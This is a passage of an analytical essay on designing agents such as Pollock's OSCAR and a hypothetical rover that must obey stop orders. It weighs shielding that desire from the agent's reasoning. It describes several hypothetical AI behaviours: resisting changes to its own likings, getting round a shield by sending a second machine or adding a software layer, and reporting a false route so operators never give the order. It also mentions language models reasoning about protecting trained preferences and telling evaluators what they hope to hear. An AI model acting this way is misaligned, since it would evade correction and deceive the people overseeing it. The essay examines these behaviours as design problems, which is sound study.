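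The revised formula also causes a problem for Pollock's agents, which are supposed to acquire new likings through conditioning. A new rover that judged every change by its first likings might try to prevent later ones from forming. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in agents meant to learn their utility functions from experience, where a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A designer would need a way to distinguish changes that improve an agent's likings from changes that corrupt them, and neither formula provides one.

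### Shielding a desire from reasoning

Designers could instead prevent the agent from reasoning away certain desires. In OSCAR, for example, they could prevent any belief from defeating the step from wanting to stop to making that a goal. The rover would no longer be fully rational in Pollock's sense, but it would stay off the scientists' site.

The shield would also protect the desire when it was wrong. The rover would stop even in the path of a flood, or when a vandal copied the signal. Whether the shield is worth having depends on how often the rover is right when it disagrees with an order. Suppose obeying a mistaken order does the engineers 5 units of harm, and ignoring a correct one does 30. If the rover disagrees with 100 orders and is right 10 times, obeying them all does 10 × 5 = 50 units of harm, while ignoring them all does 90 × 30 = 2,700. If it is right 90 times, obeying does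 450 and ignoring does 300. With these figures, the shield is worth having unless the rover is right in more than about 86 per cent of disagreements. Harm here is measured by what the engineers value, so a rover with excellent beliefs but poor likings could still be right much less often than that.

An agent might also find a way round the shield. Omohundro imagines designers who make a system feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to try to get around this, perhaps by building other agents to do the work or by adding a new layer of software on top of its basic code. Similarly, the rover could stop when ordered but send a second machine across the site. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that systems will treat their own irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement, and a desire that the rover's reasoning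 always opposes would look like an irrationality. These objections are most serious for agents that can redesign themselves or build others, and a shield might work well in a rover that can do neither.

Designers could also penalize self-modification, but Everitt and colleagues think this is unnecessary for a realistic agent. A penalty could discourage useful changes, such as replacing a program with a faster one that makes the same choices. A penalty that allowed only the useful changes might be hard to write.

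Engineers could avoid a conflict between the desire and the agent's reasoning by building deference into its likings. Suppose driving on after an order to stop lowers the rover's liking by 10 in total. The drive across the site is then worth 5.2 − 10 = −4.8, so the rover's own reasoning leads it to stop. Switching off its radio wouldn't avoid the penalty, because Pollock's correction for missing beliefs would still count the order it hadn't heard. But it could gain by keeping the operators from giving the order, perhaps by reporting a false route. A penalty of 10 also wouldn't stop the rover from finishing a drive worth 30, and a very large one might make it avoid any place where an order seemed likely.

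Shielding may also be morally objectionable. According to Hitchcock, Pollock believed that a completed OSCAR would have thoughts and feelings much like ours, and therefore the same moral standing as a human being. If he was right, it would be hard to justify permanently preventing OSCAR from questioning its desire to obey.

Protecting built-in desires from an agent's reasoning is easier to defend if the protection is temporary. Pollock compares new agents to infants, who need adults to protect them while they learn about the world, and he thinks artificial agents will also need protection and tutoring at first. A new rover has little evidence about what it will like, so its conclusions are a weak basis for abandoning a default desire. The tutoring could include explanations, which Anthropic and OpenAI give their models in written principles.

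The engineers would then have to decide when to remove the shield. They could record the rover's disagreements while it still had to obey, and check afterwards how often it had been right. But a rover that wanted to be free of the shield would have a reason to give the answers the engineers hoped for, and researchers have reported language models reasoning in tests about how to protect the preferences they acquired in training. The engineers could reduce the risk by starting with desires whose loss would do little harm. They might let the rover revise its charging threshold in the first year, and wait much longer before letting it revise its desire to stop.
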